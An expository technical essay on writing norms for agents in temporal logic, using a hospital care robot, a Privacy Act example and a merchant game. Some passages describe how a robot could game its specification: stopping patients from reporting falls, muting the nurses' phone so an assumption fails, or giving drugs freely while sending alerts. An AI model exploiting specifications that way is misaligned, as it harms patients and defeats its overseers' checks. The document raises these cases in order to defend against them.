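| {C} | compliant | N2 false |
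| {C, A} | compliant | N4 false |

N1 to N4 give the correct result only for the first row. Because F A means that A will happen, N2 requires anyone with a court order to use it. N4 requires anyone who collects personal information to collect medical information too. An organisation that collected only personal information and destroyed it would therefore fail, while one that also collected the medical records would pass.

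In *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018) repeat their reply. They add that B would be better expressed as a property of the whole trace, since it means that nobody reads the data before it is destroyed. In LTL this is ¬Read U Destroyed.

Governatori anticipated this reply in the conclusion of his paper. He accepted that his example counts against one way of using LTL and not against LTL itself, since someone could list the lawful traces and write formulas to fit them. He considered that useless because people would first have to work out which norms hold at what times and which traces violate them, and because the formulas would come from the system under test, so the test would always succeed and show nothing. In the announcement of a talk from 2017 or later, he still argued that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms.

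His point about testing doesn't apply to the three formulas above. Alechina and colleagues derived them from the Act, without looking at any organisation's behaviour, and a check against them can fail, as it does for the organisation in his example.

He is right, though, that people did the normative reasoning. Section 3 refers to a permission, but the three formulas don't. Alechina and colleagues worked out that the Act permits collecting personal information exactly when C is true, and wrote C instead. If parliament made consent a second ground for collecting personal information, a logic with permissions would need one new rule, and section 3 would then cover consent automatically. In LTL, an engineer would have to replace C in all three formulas and notice that the change affects medical information as well.

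Alechina and colleagues have shown that LTL can describe the traces that comply with the Act, including those in which a breach is compensated. Governatori has shown that translating an Act clause by clause, with F for permission, can give the wrong verdict. He also concludes that LTL is unsuitable for norms, but whether that follows depends on how much it matters that someone must reason about the norms first. The synthesis algorithm can do this reasoning in place of a person, at least for the kinds of rules it can handle, but it relies on a deontic logic and an exponential number of calls to the prover.

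Governatori notes that his paradox arises in standard deontic logic as well as in temporal logic. After a compensated breach, the situation is still legal, though less than ideal. A logic that counts something as permitted if it is true in at least one legal situation will therefore count the breach as permitted.

### Duties that come into force after a breach

The defence in section 2 resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when someone has broken another norm. Such obligations are common in law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of the Act, which requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk AI system that doesn't conform to the rules. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a medicine cabinet that ought to be full. If it isn't, the agent ought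 to place an order next.

A contrary-to-duty obligation is easy to mistake for an exception. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a cottage that must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A fence is allowed if the cottage is by the sea. This last rule is an exception, so a seaside fence breaks no rule and can be any colour. Inland, a white fence is better than a red one because it meets the contrary-to-duty obligation, but it still breaks the ban.

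Suppose the hospital requires the robot to alert a nurse at the same step whenever it gives an unprescribed drug. This duty is written O(b|e), and the ban remains in force. If the hospital also allows such drugs under an emergency authorisation, the trigger should be e ∧ ¬c, because an authorised dose isn't a breach. Governatori makes the same point about the Privacy Act. If collecting personal information were enough to trigger the duty to destroy it, an organisation would have to destroy data that a court had ordered it to collect.

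Contrary-to-duty obligations have troubled deontic logic for decades. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* describes the puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 as the one that has received the most attention. It consists of four sentences:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. (O go)
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. (O(go → tell))
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. (¬go → O ¬tell)
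- He doesn't go. (¬go)

These sentences are consistent in ordinary English, and none of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic, O go and O(go → tell) imply O tell, while ¬go → O ¬tell and ¬go imply O ¬tell. So Jones ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to, which contradicts the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Writing "if he goes, he ought to tell them" as go → O tell removes the contradiction, but this formula follows from ¬go, because a conditional with a false first part is true, and so it adds nothing to ¬go.

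James Forrester's "gentle murder" puzzle of 1984 needs only two rules: you ought not to kill, and if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Someone who kills therefore ought to kill gently, which entails killing. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the killer ought to kill, contrary to the first rule.

Ranking possible worlds avoids the contradiction. The best worlds contain no murder, and the best of the worlds with a murder contain a gentle one, so both rules can be true. But *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* notes that logics of this kind have trouble with factual detachment, the step from a conditional obligation and the relevant facts to an obligation that applies now. A robot that has just given an unprescribed drug needs this step to work out that it should alert a nurse.

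Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, allow an obligation and a prohibition of the same act to coexist at a step if the agent has violated one of them. A killer is then both obliged and forbidden to kill, without contradiction. Their traces list obligations and prohibitions as well as facts, while ordinary LTL traces list only facts. The full logic is computationally harder than LTL, but a fragment that covers planning with deontic goals translates into LTL with only polynomial growth in size.

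### Full and weak compliance

Compliance specifications in LTL don't run into these contradictions, because they describe what happens and never state that anything is obligatory. They have a different problem with contrary-to-duty obligations, which Neufeld and colleagues set out in two propositions. They define two standards for a set of norms:

- A trace is fully compliant if it complies with every obligation in the set.
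- A trace is weakly compliant if, for every obligation it violates, the set contains a contrary-to-duty obligation for that violation and the trace complies with it.

Let the primary duty be O(p|q) and the secondary duty O(r|s), where s is true exactly when q is true and p is false. In the hospital's case, the primary duty is the ban on unprescribed drugs, so q is always true and p is ¬e. The secondary duty is to alert a nurse, so s is e and r is b. Both propositions assume that no other obligation conflicts with either duty.

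**Proposition 1.** Under full compliance, deleting the secondary duty leaves an equivalent specification.

*Proof.* A trace that complies with every obligation complies with every obligation other than the secondary duty. Conversely, a trace that complies with all the others complies with the primary duty, so q ∧ ¬p is never true on it. Then s is never true, nothing triggers the secondary duty, and the trace cannot violate it. The trace is therefore fully compliant with the original set.

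In the hospital example, G ¬e ∧ G(e → b) is equivalent to G ¬e. Once the robot has given an unprescribed drug, the formula is false whether or not the robot alerts a nurse, so it gives the robot no reason to alert one.

**Proposition 2.** Under weak compliance, deleting the primary duty leaves an equivalent specification, provided that no norm has the primary obligation as its trigger and the secondary duty has no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own.

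*Proof.* If a trace is weakly compliant with the whole set, it meets a contrary-to-duty obligation for every obligation it violates. Deleting the primary duty leaves the other pairs intact and triggers no new obligation, so the trace is weakly compliant with the smaller set. Conversely, suppose a trace is weakly compliant with the smaller set. The secondary duty has no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own, so the trace must comply with it. If the trace violates the primary duty, complying with the secondary duty makes up for the violation. The trace is therefore weakly compliant with the whole set.

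The step about leaving the other pairs intact holds only if the primary duty is not the secondary duty of some other norm, a condition the paper doesn't state. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, a customer has to pay an invoice within 7 days. A customer who misses that deadline has to pay 5% extra within 15 days, and one who misses that too has to pay 10% extra within a month. A customer who pays with 5% extra on day 12 is weakly compliant. The duty to pay 10% extra has no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own, so an engineer could delete the duty to pay 5% extra under Proposition 2 as stated. But then nothing would make up for missing the 7-day limit, and the same customer would no longer be weakly compliant.

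For the hospital, Proposition 2 leaves only G(e → b). This is equivalent to G(¬b → ¬e), which an engineer would write for an exception allowing the robot to give unprescribed drugs as long as it alerts a nurse. So in LTL the secondary duty on its own is equivalent to an exception, and by Proposition 1, keeping the ban makes the secondary duty redundant. The robot could give any number of unprescribed drugs and still satisfy G(e → b) by sending an alert each time.

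Whether this matters depends on the norm. For the Privacy Act, the formula G(¬C → ¬D) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) covers both compliant and compensated traces, but it contains no ban on collecting personal information. That may be acceptable, since the Act treats destroying the information as a defence. Neufeld and colleagues accept weak compliance for legal compensation of this kind but reject it for the gentle murder, because a duty to kill gently should not permit killing.

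Both propositions concern a single formula, which can only divide traces into two groups. A primary and a secondary duty require at least three: traces with no breach, traces where the agent makes up for its breach, and traces where it doesn't. The three formulas for the Privacy Act make this distinction, so LTL can express it. But an agent also needs to know that it should aim for a compliant trace and settle for a compensated one only if it can't comply, and none of the three formulas expresses that preference.

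### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues show the practical effect in the merchant game. When bandits attack in a dangerous area, the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by giving up its goods. Escape always fails in this version. The merchant has to follow two norms:

- Stay out of dangerous areas.
- In a dangerous area, negotiate.

The merchant cannot reach the market without entering one dangerous area. Later it can choose between a safe route and a more profitable one through another dangerous area. A merchant that sensibly followed both norms would negotiate in the unavoidable area and then take the safe route.

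| Method | Requirement | Best route for the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | G ¬at_danger | Stays in its home area and never reaches the market |
| Weak compliance | G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)) | Goes through both dangerous areas, giving up its goods |
| Supervisor using deontic logic | Both norms, applied afresh at each step | Enters only the area it cannot avoid, and negotiates there |

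Here "empty" means that the merchant is carrying nothing. The algorithm produces the full-compliance formula directly: it lists several bad combinations that all include at_danger, and these reduce to a ban on at_danger. For the weak-compliance formula, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the primary norm, as Proposition 2 allows, and ran the algorithm again. As a side effect, a merchant that enters a dangerous area with nothing to give up violates this formula at once, so it has a reason to gather something for the bandits first.

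Neufeld and colleagues picked the two LTL routes by hand instead of training agents, because the software for enforcing the formulas was still under development. For each formula, they chose the best route that satisfied it. The comparison therefore shows what each formula allows, but is weaker evidence of what an agent would learn from it.

The supervisor succeeds because it reapplies the norms at every step. It translates the merchant's current situation into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover derives which actions comply. If no action complies, the supervisor selects those that violate the norms least. Entering the unavoidable dangerous area violates the primary norm but does not cancel it, so the supervisor still steers the merchant away from the other dangerous area.

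The prover has to run while the merchant is acting, which slows the merchant down. The supervisor also blocks only immediate violations, so it can't steer the merchant away in advance from situations where every action breaks a norm. In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues instead build the norms into training and give each violation its own penalty, so a merchant that has already entered a dangerous area still has a reason to negotiate.

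## Checking the formulas before the agent runs

Software that enforces a formula also enforces the mistakes in it. Before the care robot starts work, the engineer can look for mistakes by asking four questions in this order:

1. Does each formula give the right verdict on example traces?
2. Can all the formulas be true together?
3. Can the trigger of each duty occur?
4. Can the robot keep the rules whatever patients and staff do?

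Example traces come first because the other checks don't test whether the formulas express the intended rules. A program can prove that the rules are consistent even if they are not the rules the hospital wanted.

### Comparing each formula with example traces

Rereading a formula is a weak safeguard because people misread LTL in predictable ways. Greenman and colleagues tested this in four rounds. In the first, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions for one another, and the team built a survey from the questions that exposed the most errors. The team then gave versions of the survey to 57 students, to 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and finally to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

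| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G, which happened at least once on every question. When reading formulas, many participants misread U as W, including half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud. An engineer with this misconception would approve ¬e U c as the consent rule, even though it requires the patient to consent eventually.

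Fifteen students and some of the researchers made another mistake when asked for a formula saying that a light is on in exactly one state. In the ward example, their formula would be F(b ∧ X G ¬b), for "exactly one alert". They apparently expected F to pick out the first alert. But any alert can satisfy F, including the last of several, so the formula is true of {b}, {b}. The correct version is ¬b U (b ∧ X G ¬b).

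Participants had no software to test their formulas, so engineers with such tools may do better. But Greenman and colleagues point out that testing a system against a formula won't reveal a mistake that both contain.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, found similar errors among the users of an online tutor. About 254 people answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong, and a missing G was again the most common cause. One question has the same form as the ward's rule about falls. In the ward's letters, the right answer is G(a → F b), and the tutor can generate the wrong answers a → F b, G(a → b) and F(a → b), each of which matches a known misconception. Two short traces are enough to pick out the right one:

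| Formula | {a}, {b} | { }, {a} |
|---|---|---|
| G(a → F b) | true | false |
| a → F b | true | true |
| G(a → b) | false | false |
| F(a → b) | true | true |

The hospital allows the trace {a}, {b}, in which a nurse gets an alert one step after the fall. It forbids the trace { }, {a}, in which nobody gets an alert after the fall. Only G(a → F b) is consistent with both verdicts, and a nurse could give those verdicts without knowing LTL.

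Prasad, Austen and colleagues turned this idea into a tool in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. The tool starts with several candidate formulas, finds traces that satisfy some of them but not others, and has the user accept or reject each trace. It discards a candidate once two of the user's judgments contradict it. If no candidate remains, either none was right or the user's judgments were inconsistent, and the hospital should not use any of the formulas yet.

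In the study of this tool, crowdworkers who were not assumed to know LTL got the right result in 56% of attempts at three tasks, one of which was a rule of the form G(a → F b). In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL got 43% and 44% right on the same tasks. The comparison is somewhat biased in the tool's favor, because the right formula was always among the candidates, while the trained participants had to write their own. The crowdworkers also did clearly better on only one task, the light that is on exactly once.

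The same researchers ran a fairer comparison on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. Some participants chose directly from a list of candidates, and others judged examples. On two of the four tasks, judging examples raised the share of correct answers from about a quarter to 60–72%.

A program can find the distinguishing traces. The procedure in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) compares two LTLf formulas by first trying every trace up to a certain length. If the formulas agree on all of these, it can build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which one formula is true and the other false. If this automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent. The procedure can also skip traces that could never happen, such as one in which the robot gives drugs from a sealed drawer, so nobody has to judge them.

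### Formulas written by language models

An engineer may prefer to have a language model translate the hospital's rules into formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tried this with 15 requirements from real software documents and six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They judged 450 formulas by hand and concluded that general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for this work. They also had each model explain how the parts of its formula correspond to the parts of the requirement, to help people who don't know LTL check the result.

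Reversing an implication can turn an exception into a duty, so the direction of each one needs checking. G(e → c) lets the robot give an unprescribed drug (e) only while a doctor's emergency authorisation (c) is in force. The reversed formula, G(c → e), requires the robot to give such a drug at every step while the authorisation lasts.

Older models did much worse. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sentences from textbooks and from the survey by Greenman and colleagues. A program checked whether each output was equivalent to the intended formula. On average 24% were, and about half were not valid formulas. When the models had to build the formula as a Python data structure, the best one got over 61% right. The models typically made the same errors as people, such as applying an operator to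 too much or too little of the formula, or using F in place of G.

The models were also unreliable at judging traces. Even with the Python format, they rejected 22% of the traces that satisfied a formula and accepted 19% of those that violated it. The engineer should therefore check traces against formulas with an ordinary program, which applies the truth conditions exactly.

Some translators have more trouble with the propositions than with the operators. *GinSign* (2025) reports that one translator got the operators right in 95% to 99% of cases, but only 46% to 60% when the propositions had to be right as well. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula only 8.3% of the time, or 14.7% with five examples to follow, mainly because it used the wrong names for propositions or invented new ones. On the ward, a model could write G(a → F b) correctly but define a as "a patient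 has reported a fall", and the robot could then avoid its duty by stopping patients from reporting falls. In other tests the operators are the bigger problem. When Danso and colleagues gave models 56 security requirements and let them choose the propositions, the main source of error was operators with the wrong scope.

Additional software reduces these errors. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small open model went from 31% to 67% correct when the software forced it to write valid formulas and showed it relevant examples. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and probably make fewer mistakes. But "if a patient falls, alert a nurse" doesn't specify how soon the alert is due, so even a perfect translator could not work that out from the sentence.

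Models can help with the checking too. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) have one model translate a company's manual into LTL while another writes test traces from the manual and labels them as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these labels with the formulas' results, and the models revise whichever seems wrong. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is only some evidence that the formulas match the manual. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the program won't detect the error. The hospital therefore still needs someone who knows the rule to label some of the traces.

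### Testing whether all the rules can hold together

A set of formulas is satisfiable if at least one trace makes all of them true. Formulas that pass every test individually can still fail this one. Suppose the ward has these three rules:

- F b: the robot sends at least one alert each shift, to test the line.
- ¬b W a: the robot sends no alert until a patient has fallen.
- G ¬a: no patient falls.

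Any two of the formulas ¬b W a, F b and G ¬a can hold together, but all three cannot. The trace {a}, {b} satisfies ¬b W a and F b, a shift with one test call satisfies F b and G ¬a, and an empty shift satisfies ¬b W a and G ¬a. But if nobody falls, ¬b W a forbids every alert, which contradicts F b. Testing pairs would miss this conflict, so the engineer has to join all the formulas with ∧ and test the result.

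When the test fails, the program reports that no trace exists. The engineer can find the cause by removing one formula at a time and testing again. Here each removal makes the rest satisfiable, so all three rules contribute to the conflict. The mistake is probably G ¬a, which states a target for the hospital's fall prevention rather than a duty of the robot. If every rule in a conflict belongs in the set, someone has to decide which one to override.

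An undetected conflict can make other checks meaningless. A program usually tests whether the specification guarantees G ¬e by searching for a trace that satisfies the specification and contains e. If no trace satisfies the specification, the search finds nothing and the program reports a guarantee. It would also report that the specification guarantees F e.

The test should use finite traces if the robot's work ends and infinite traces otherwise. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to keep returning to the patient and keep leaving to see others. If g again means "the robot is beside the patient", this requirement is G F g ∧ G F ¬g. On an infinite trace, the robot can satisfy it by alternating between the two. On a shift that ends, the formula requires both g and ¬g to hold at the last step, so it is unsatisfiable.

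The program also has no information about the ward beyond what the formulas contain. It would accept a trace in which the robot is beside the patient and in the pharmacy at the same step, unless the engineer adds a formula that rules this out. Without such formulas, rules that conflict in practice can pass the test.

Satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete, which means that a program can decide it using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory can be translated into it efficiently. Bauer and Haslum show in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that the problem is just as hard for finite traces whose last step is treated as repeating forever, a common convention in planning. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that satisfiability for LTLf is also PSPACE-complete. The usual methods can take exponential time in the worst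 case, but a few short rules for a ward should cause no difficulty.

A formula can pass a satisfiability test and still not make sense. One mistake that Greenman and colleagues often saw was G r U ¬r, where r = "the red light is on". They call it unsatisfiable, but under the usual truth conditions it would pass the test, because it is true if the light is off at step 0, when U requires nothing of its first part. If the light is on at step 0, the formula is false, because G r requires the light to stay on forever. Checking the formula against the trace {r}, { }, on which the light is on and then goes off, would expose the mistake.

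### Testing whether the trigger can occur

Suppose a ward manager who wants quiet adds the rule G ¬b, "no alerts", to G(a → F b), "every fall is eventually followed by an alert". The two formulas are satisfiable together, but the robot can comply with both only on a day when nobody falls. G(a → F b) is then vacuously satisfied, meaning that it is true only because its trigger never occurs.

The engineer can detect this by adding F a to the specification and testing satisfiability again. The resulting formula, G(a → F b) ∧ G ¬b ∧ F a, is unsatisfiable, so the rules can be satisfied only if a fall never occurs. Each conditional obligation needs its own test of this kind.

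A trigger can also be impossible because of how the ward is set up. If nobody has connected the fall sensor, a is false at every step, and G(a → F b) is true of any robot, including one without a radio. To find such faults, the engineer needs a model of the ward that includes the sensors, and can then use a program to check whether a is true at any step in any trace of the model.

A more general version of this test applies to formulas with several parts. The engineer replaces one part with ⊥, which is always false, and checks whether the result still holds on every trace of the model. For example, replacing b in G(a → F b) gives G(a → F ⊥), which is equivalent to G ¬a. If G ¬a holds on every trace, the original formula holds whether or not the robot sends alerts, so verifying the original formula is no evidence that the robot sends any.

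The ban with an exception, G(¬c → ¬e), applies only when no emergency authorisation (c) is in force. If a software fault makes c always true, the ban never applies and the robot can give any drug without breaking it. The engineer should therefore confirm that c can be false as well as true.

A vacuous duty isn't always a mistake. For example, a specification might contain the ban G ¬e and the duty to alert a nurse after breaking it, G(e → b). Adding F e makes the specification unsatisfiable, which means the duty can never come into force. The same is true of every contrary-to-duty obligation whose primary rule is in the same specification. To find out whether the duty to alert works, the engineer has to test it without the ban.

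Greenman and colleagues write that such tests guard against one kind of error, but that a formula can pass them and still be wrong. For instance, F(a → b) is the wrong formula for the duty to alert a nurse even if patients fall every day.

### Testing whether the robot can keep the rules

A satisfiable rule is true on some trace, but that trace may depend on luck or other people's help. A rule is realizable if the robot has a policy that makes it true whatever the environment does. The environment includes everything the robot doesn't control, such as patients, staff and equipment.

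An engineer can test this by treating the ward as a game between the robot and the environment. Take a robot that can connect an infusion pump, and let e again include continuing an infusion after its prescription has expired. The game has five states:

| State | Situation | Who decides | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | The robot is at its base | Robot | s0, s1 |
| s1 | The robot is at the bedside with the pump | Robot | s0, s2 |
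| s2 | The pump is connected and about to start by itself | Nobody | s3 |
| s3 | The pump is running and only a nurse can stop it | Environment | s0, s4 |
| s4 | The prescription has expired and the pump is still running (e is true) | Nobody | s4 |

From s3, either the infusion finishes in time and the robot returns to s0, or the prescription expires first and the robot moves to s4.

The method works backwards from e. It marks a state as lost if the robot can no longer guarantee G ¬e from there:

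1. s4 is lost because e is true in it.
2. s3 is lost because the environment can move from it to s4.
3. s2 is lost because it leads only to s3.
4. s1 is not lost, because the robot can return to s0. Nor is s0, where the robot can stay. No further state qualifies, so the method stops.

In general, a state where the environment decides is lost if at least one of its moves leads to a lost state. A state where the robot decides is lost only if all of its moves do.

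To guarantee G ¬e, the robot must therefore never enter s3. It must also never enter s2, so it may not connect the pump at all. A robot that looked only one step ahead would miss this, since e is false in both s2 and s3.

The result may seem too cautious if prescriptions hardly ever expire during an infusion. The method treats the environment as an opponent and ignores probabilities, so s3 counts as lost even if the risk is one in a million. If the hospital wants the robot to give infusions, it could fit a stop button that the robot can press in time. The robot could then leave s3 safely, so neither s2 nor s3 would be lost.

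Anand and colleagues use a game of this kind to supervise language models that carry out office procedures with software tools. Their program marks an action as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable, and it can use these marks to block or redirect the agent as it works. It also stops the agent from declaring its task finished while a duty is still unfulfilled.

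For a ban, the backward search takes time roughly proportional to the number of possible moves. Rules with F need a more complicated search, because the robot must also make progress towards meeting its obligations. For arbitrary LTL formulas, deciding realizability can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so it is much harder than deciding satisfiability.

### When a duty depends on someone else

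The rule G(a → F b), where a means that a patient has fallen, is satisfiable, since the trace {a}, {b} makes it true. It is also realizable if b means that the robot has called a nurse, because the robot can call after every fall. But if b means that a nurse has answered, the rule is unrealizable, because a patient could fall and every nurse could ignore the calls, which would make the formula false whatever the robot does.

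| Rule | Satisfiable | Realizable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬e, where the robot can always refrain from e | yes | yes | The robot can do nothing |
| G(a → F b), with b = "the robot has called a nurse" | yes | yes | The robot can call after every fall |
| G(a → F b), with b = "a nurse has answered" | yes | no | The nurses might never answer |
| G(b → X a) ∧ G(X a → b), with b = "the robot has called a nurse" | yes | no | The robot would have to call exactly one step before each fall |

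The rule in the last row fails, although the robot controls b, because it requires knowledge of the future. A milder form of this problem can occur within a single step. Suppose the robot must call at every step where a fall occurs, G(a → b), and must not call at any other step, G(b → a). It can keep the first rule alone by calling at every step, and the second alone by never calling. It can keep both only if it detects a fall before it has to decide whether to call at that step. The engineer therefore has to specify the order of events within each step of the game and test the rules together.

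Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. People usually trace the principle to Kant. If "can" means only that some possible course of events fulfils the duty, the principle requires satisfiability, and the rule that a nurse must answer passes. If "can" means that the robot can fulfil the duty whatever others do, the principle requires realizability, and the rule fails.

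Realizability is a stricter standard than most human duties have to meet. Someone who has promised to meet a friend ought to turn up, even though a rail strike could make that impossible. An unrealizable rule can therefore still be legitimate, but no training method can produce a robot that is certain to keep it.

Whether "ought implies can" excuses a robot also depends on when the robot was able to comply. A robot in s3 can no longer guarantee G ¬e. If it connected the pump itself, it gave up that ability by leaving s1, so the principle is a poor excuse, as it is for the library user who burned the book. A second robot that takes over the ward while the pump is running never had the choice. Because realizability depends on the starting state, the engineer should test the rules from every state in which a shift can begin.

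One solution is to give the robot only the part of the duty that it controls. Let q now mean "the robot calls a nurse", and let b mean that a nurse has answered. The rule

G(a → (q W b))

requires the robot to call at every step from the fall until a nurse answers. The robot can keep this rule even if no nurse ever does. The hospital can then keep G(a → F b) as a requirement on the ward as a whole, which includes having enough staff to answer.

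### Assumptions about the environment

The hospital may still want evidence that its robot and its nurses together get help to patients. The engineer can write down what the nurses will do as an assumption, and test whether the robot can make "assumption → duty" true. Suppose a nurse answers every call at the same step or the next:

G(q → (b ∨ X b)) → G(a → F b)

This formula is realizable because the robot can call at every fall. If the assumption holds, a nurse answers each call, so the duty is fulfilled.

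The formula is also true whenever the assumption is false. Suppose the robot mutes the nurses' phone at the start of the shift, calls once and waits two steps. Nobody answers, so the assumption is false for the whole trace. The robot can then ignore every fall for the rest of the shift and still satisfy the formula.

The formula can fail to protect patients even if the robot behaves well at first. Consider this trace:

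| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and all later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | a, q | none | b | a | none |

A nurse answers the first call one step too late. This makes the assumption false, so the formula is true whatever the robot does during the whole shift. It is true here even though nobody ever hears about the second fall.

The engineer can test for the first problem by giving the robot the goal of making the assumption false in the game. If the robot has a policy that achieves this whatever the nurses do, it can satisfy the whole formula without doing its duty. Even if no such policy exists, the robot might still break the assumption with luck or a nurse's unwitting help. It is safer to use only assumptions about things the robot can't influence, and to add a separate rule forbidding it to interfere with the phone.

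The engineer should run the earlier checks on the assumption too. If it is unsatisfiable, every robot satisfies "assumption → duty". An assumption that patients never fall, G ¬a, is satisfiable but makes the duty vacuous, so the engineer should also check that the assumption and F a are satisfiable together.

The engineer can keep one late answer from cancelling everything by using duties that need no assumption, such as G(a → (q W b)). Bans should also stay outside the implication. If G ¬e is on the right-hand side, a late answer from the nurse also releases the robot from the ban on unprescribed drugs. Joining G ¬e to the implication with ∧ keeps the ban in force whether or not the assumption holds.

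The pump example shows how much can depend on an assumption. If the engineer assumes that no prescription expires during an infusion, the move from s3 to s4 disappears from the game. The method then marks only s4 as lost, and the robot may connect the pump. But the assumption doesn't stop prescriptions from expiring, and if one expires during an infusion, the robot will break the ban. Before relying on the assumption, the hospital should make someone responsible for it, for example by having the pharmacy confirm that each prescription outlasts its infusion.

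## Making an agent follow the formulas

Once the formulas have passed these checks, the engineer still has to make the robot follow them. They can use planning, which computes a policy from a model of the ward; shielding, which blocks actions that could lead to a violation; or training, which uses rewards and penalties.

| Method | What the engineer needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The probability of everything that can follow each action | The highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula |
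| Shielding | A model of everything that could happen, without probabilities | No breach of a safety property, if the model is right |
| Training | A place for the robot to practise, and penalties of the right size | At best, the policy with the highest expected reward after penalties |

### Planning with probabilities

Planners usually describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent chooses actions and chance determines what happens next. An MDP has four parts:

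- a set of states S
- the actions available in each state
- P(s, α, s′), the probability that action α in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, α), the reward for taking action α in state s

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

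A policy that depends only on the current state of the ward can't follow every rule. Under the consent rule, ¬e W c, the robot may give an unprescribed drug only if the patient has consented, and the state "at the bedside with the drug" may not record whether that happened. The solution is to run the formula's automaton alongside the MDP. For the consent rule, the automaton has the states Waiting, Consented and Breached. The combined model, called the product, pairs each state of the ward with each state of the automaton, so the robot can act differently in (bedside, Waiting) and (bedside, Consented). After each action, the ward changes according to P and the automaton changes according to which propositions are true. The product is also an MDP, so ordinary planning methods work on it.

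Each extra rule multiplies the size of the product. For a ward with 1,000 states and ten rules, each with a three-state automaton, the product could have 1,000 × 3¹⁰ states, or about 59 million.

For a safety property, the probability of satisfying the formula is 1 minus the probability of ever reaching a breached state of the product (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026, *RECREG*). A planner can minimise the probability of a breach by working backwards from the breached states. In the infusion pump example, the states are s0 (at the base), s1 (at the bedside), s2 (pump connected), s3 (pump running) and s4 (prescription expired, so e is true). Suppose a prescription expires during 1% of infusions.

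1. At s4 the probability of a breach is 1. The planner begins with 0 for every other state.
2. From s3, the probability is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.
3. s2 leads only to s3, so its probability is also 0.01.
4. At s1 the robot can return to s0, with probability 0, or connect the pump, with probability 0.01. It picks the lower figure, 0.
5. At s0 the probability is 0 too, and further rounds change nothing.

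The policy most likely to satisfy G ¬e therefore never connects the pump. A robot that gave 20 infusions in a shift would comply with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The planner does not account for how useful those infusions are, unless the engineer uses the task's rewards to choose between policies that are equally likely to comply, such as staying at the base and visiting the bedside without connecting the pump.

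These figures are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If 2% of prescriptions expired during an infusion, the chance of completing 20 infusions without a breach would be about 67%.

For a duty such as G(a → F b), the planner has a slightly different goal. In LTLf, it maximises the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state when the shift ends. Infinite traces require another kind of automaton, which accepts or rejects a trace according to the states it visits infinitely often.

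### Shielding

A shield permits only actions that keep the robot in its safe region, the set of states from which it can still guarantee the rule. For the pump this region contains s0 and s1, so the shield has just one action to block:

| State | Available actions | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | Stay at the base, go to the bedside | Both |
| s1 | Return to the base, connect the pump | Return to the base |

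Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can go before the robot's decision, where it gives the robot a list of permitted actions, or after the decision, where it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. In the second case, a robot that tried to connect the pump would return to the base instead. But the robot may never learn to stop proposing the forbidden action, so the hospital has to leave the shield on after training.

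The shield restricts the agent as little as it can. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a breach whatever the agent did afterwards. In one of their examples, an agent controls a valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres can flow in per second. The shield lets the agent open the valve freely until the level exceeds 93 litres, when three seconds of inflow could cause an overflow.

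Shielded agents performed their tasks at least as well as unshielded ones in all four of the team's simulated settings. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

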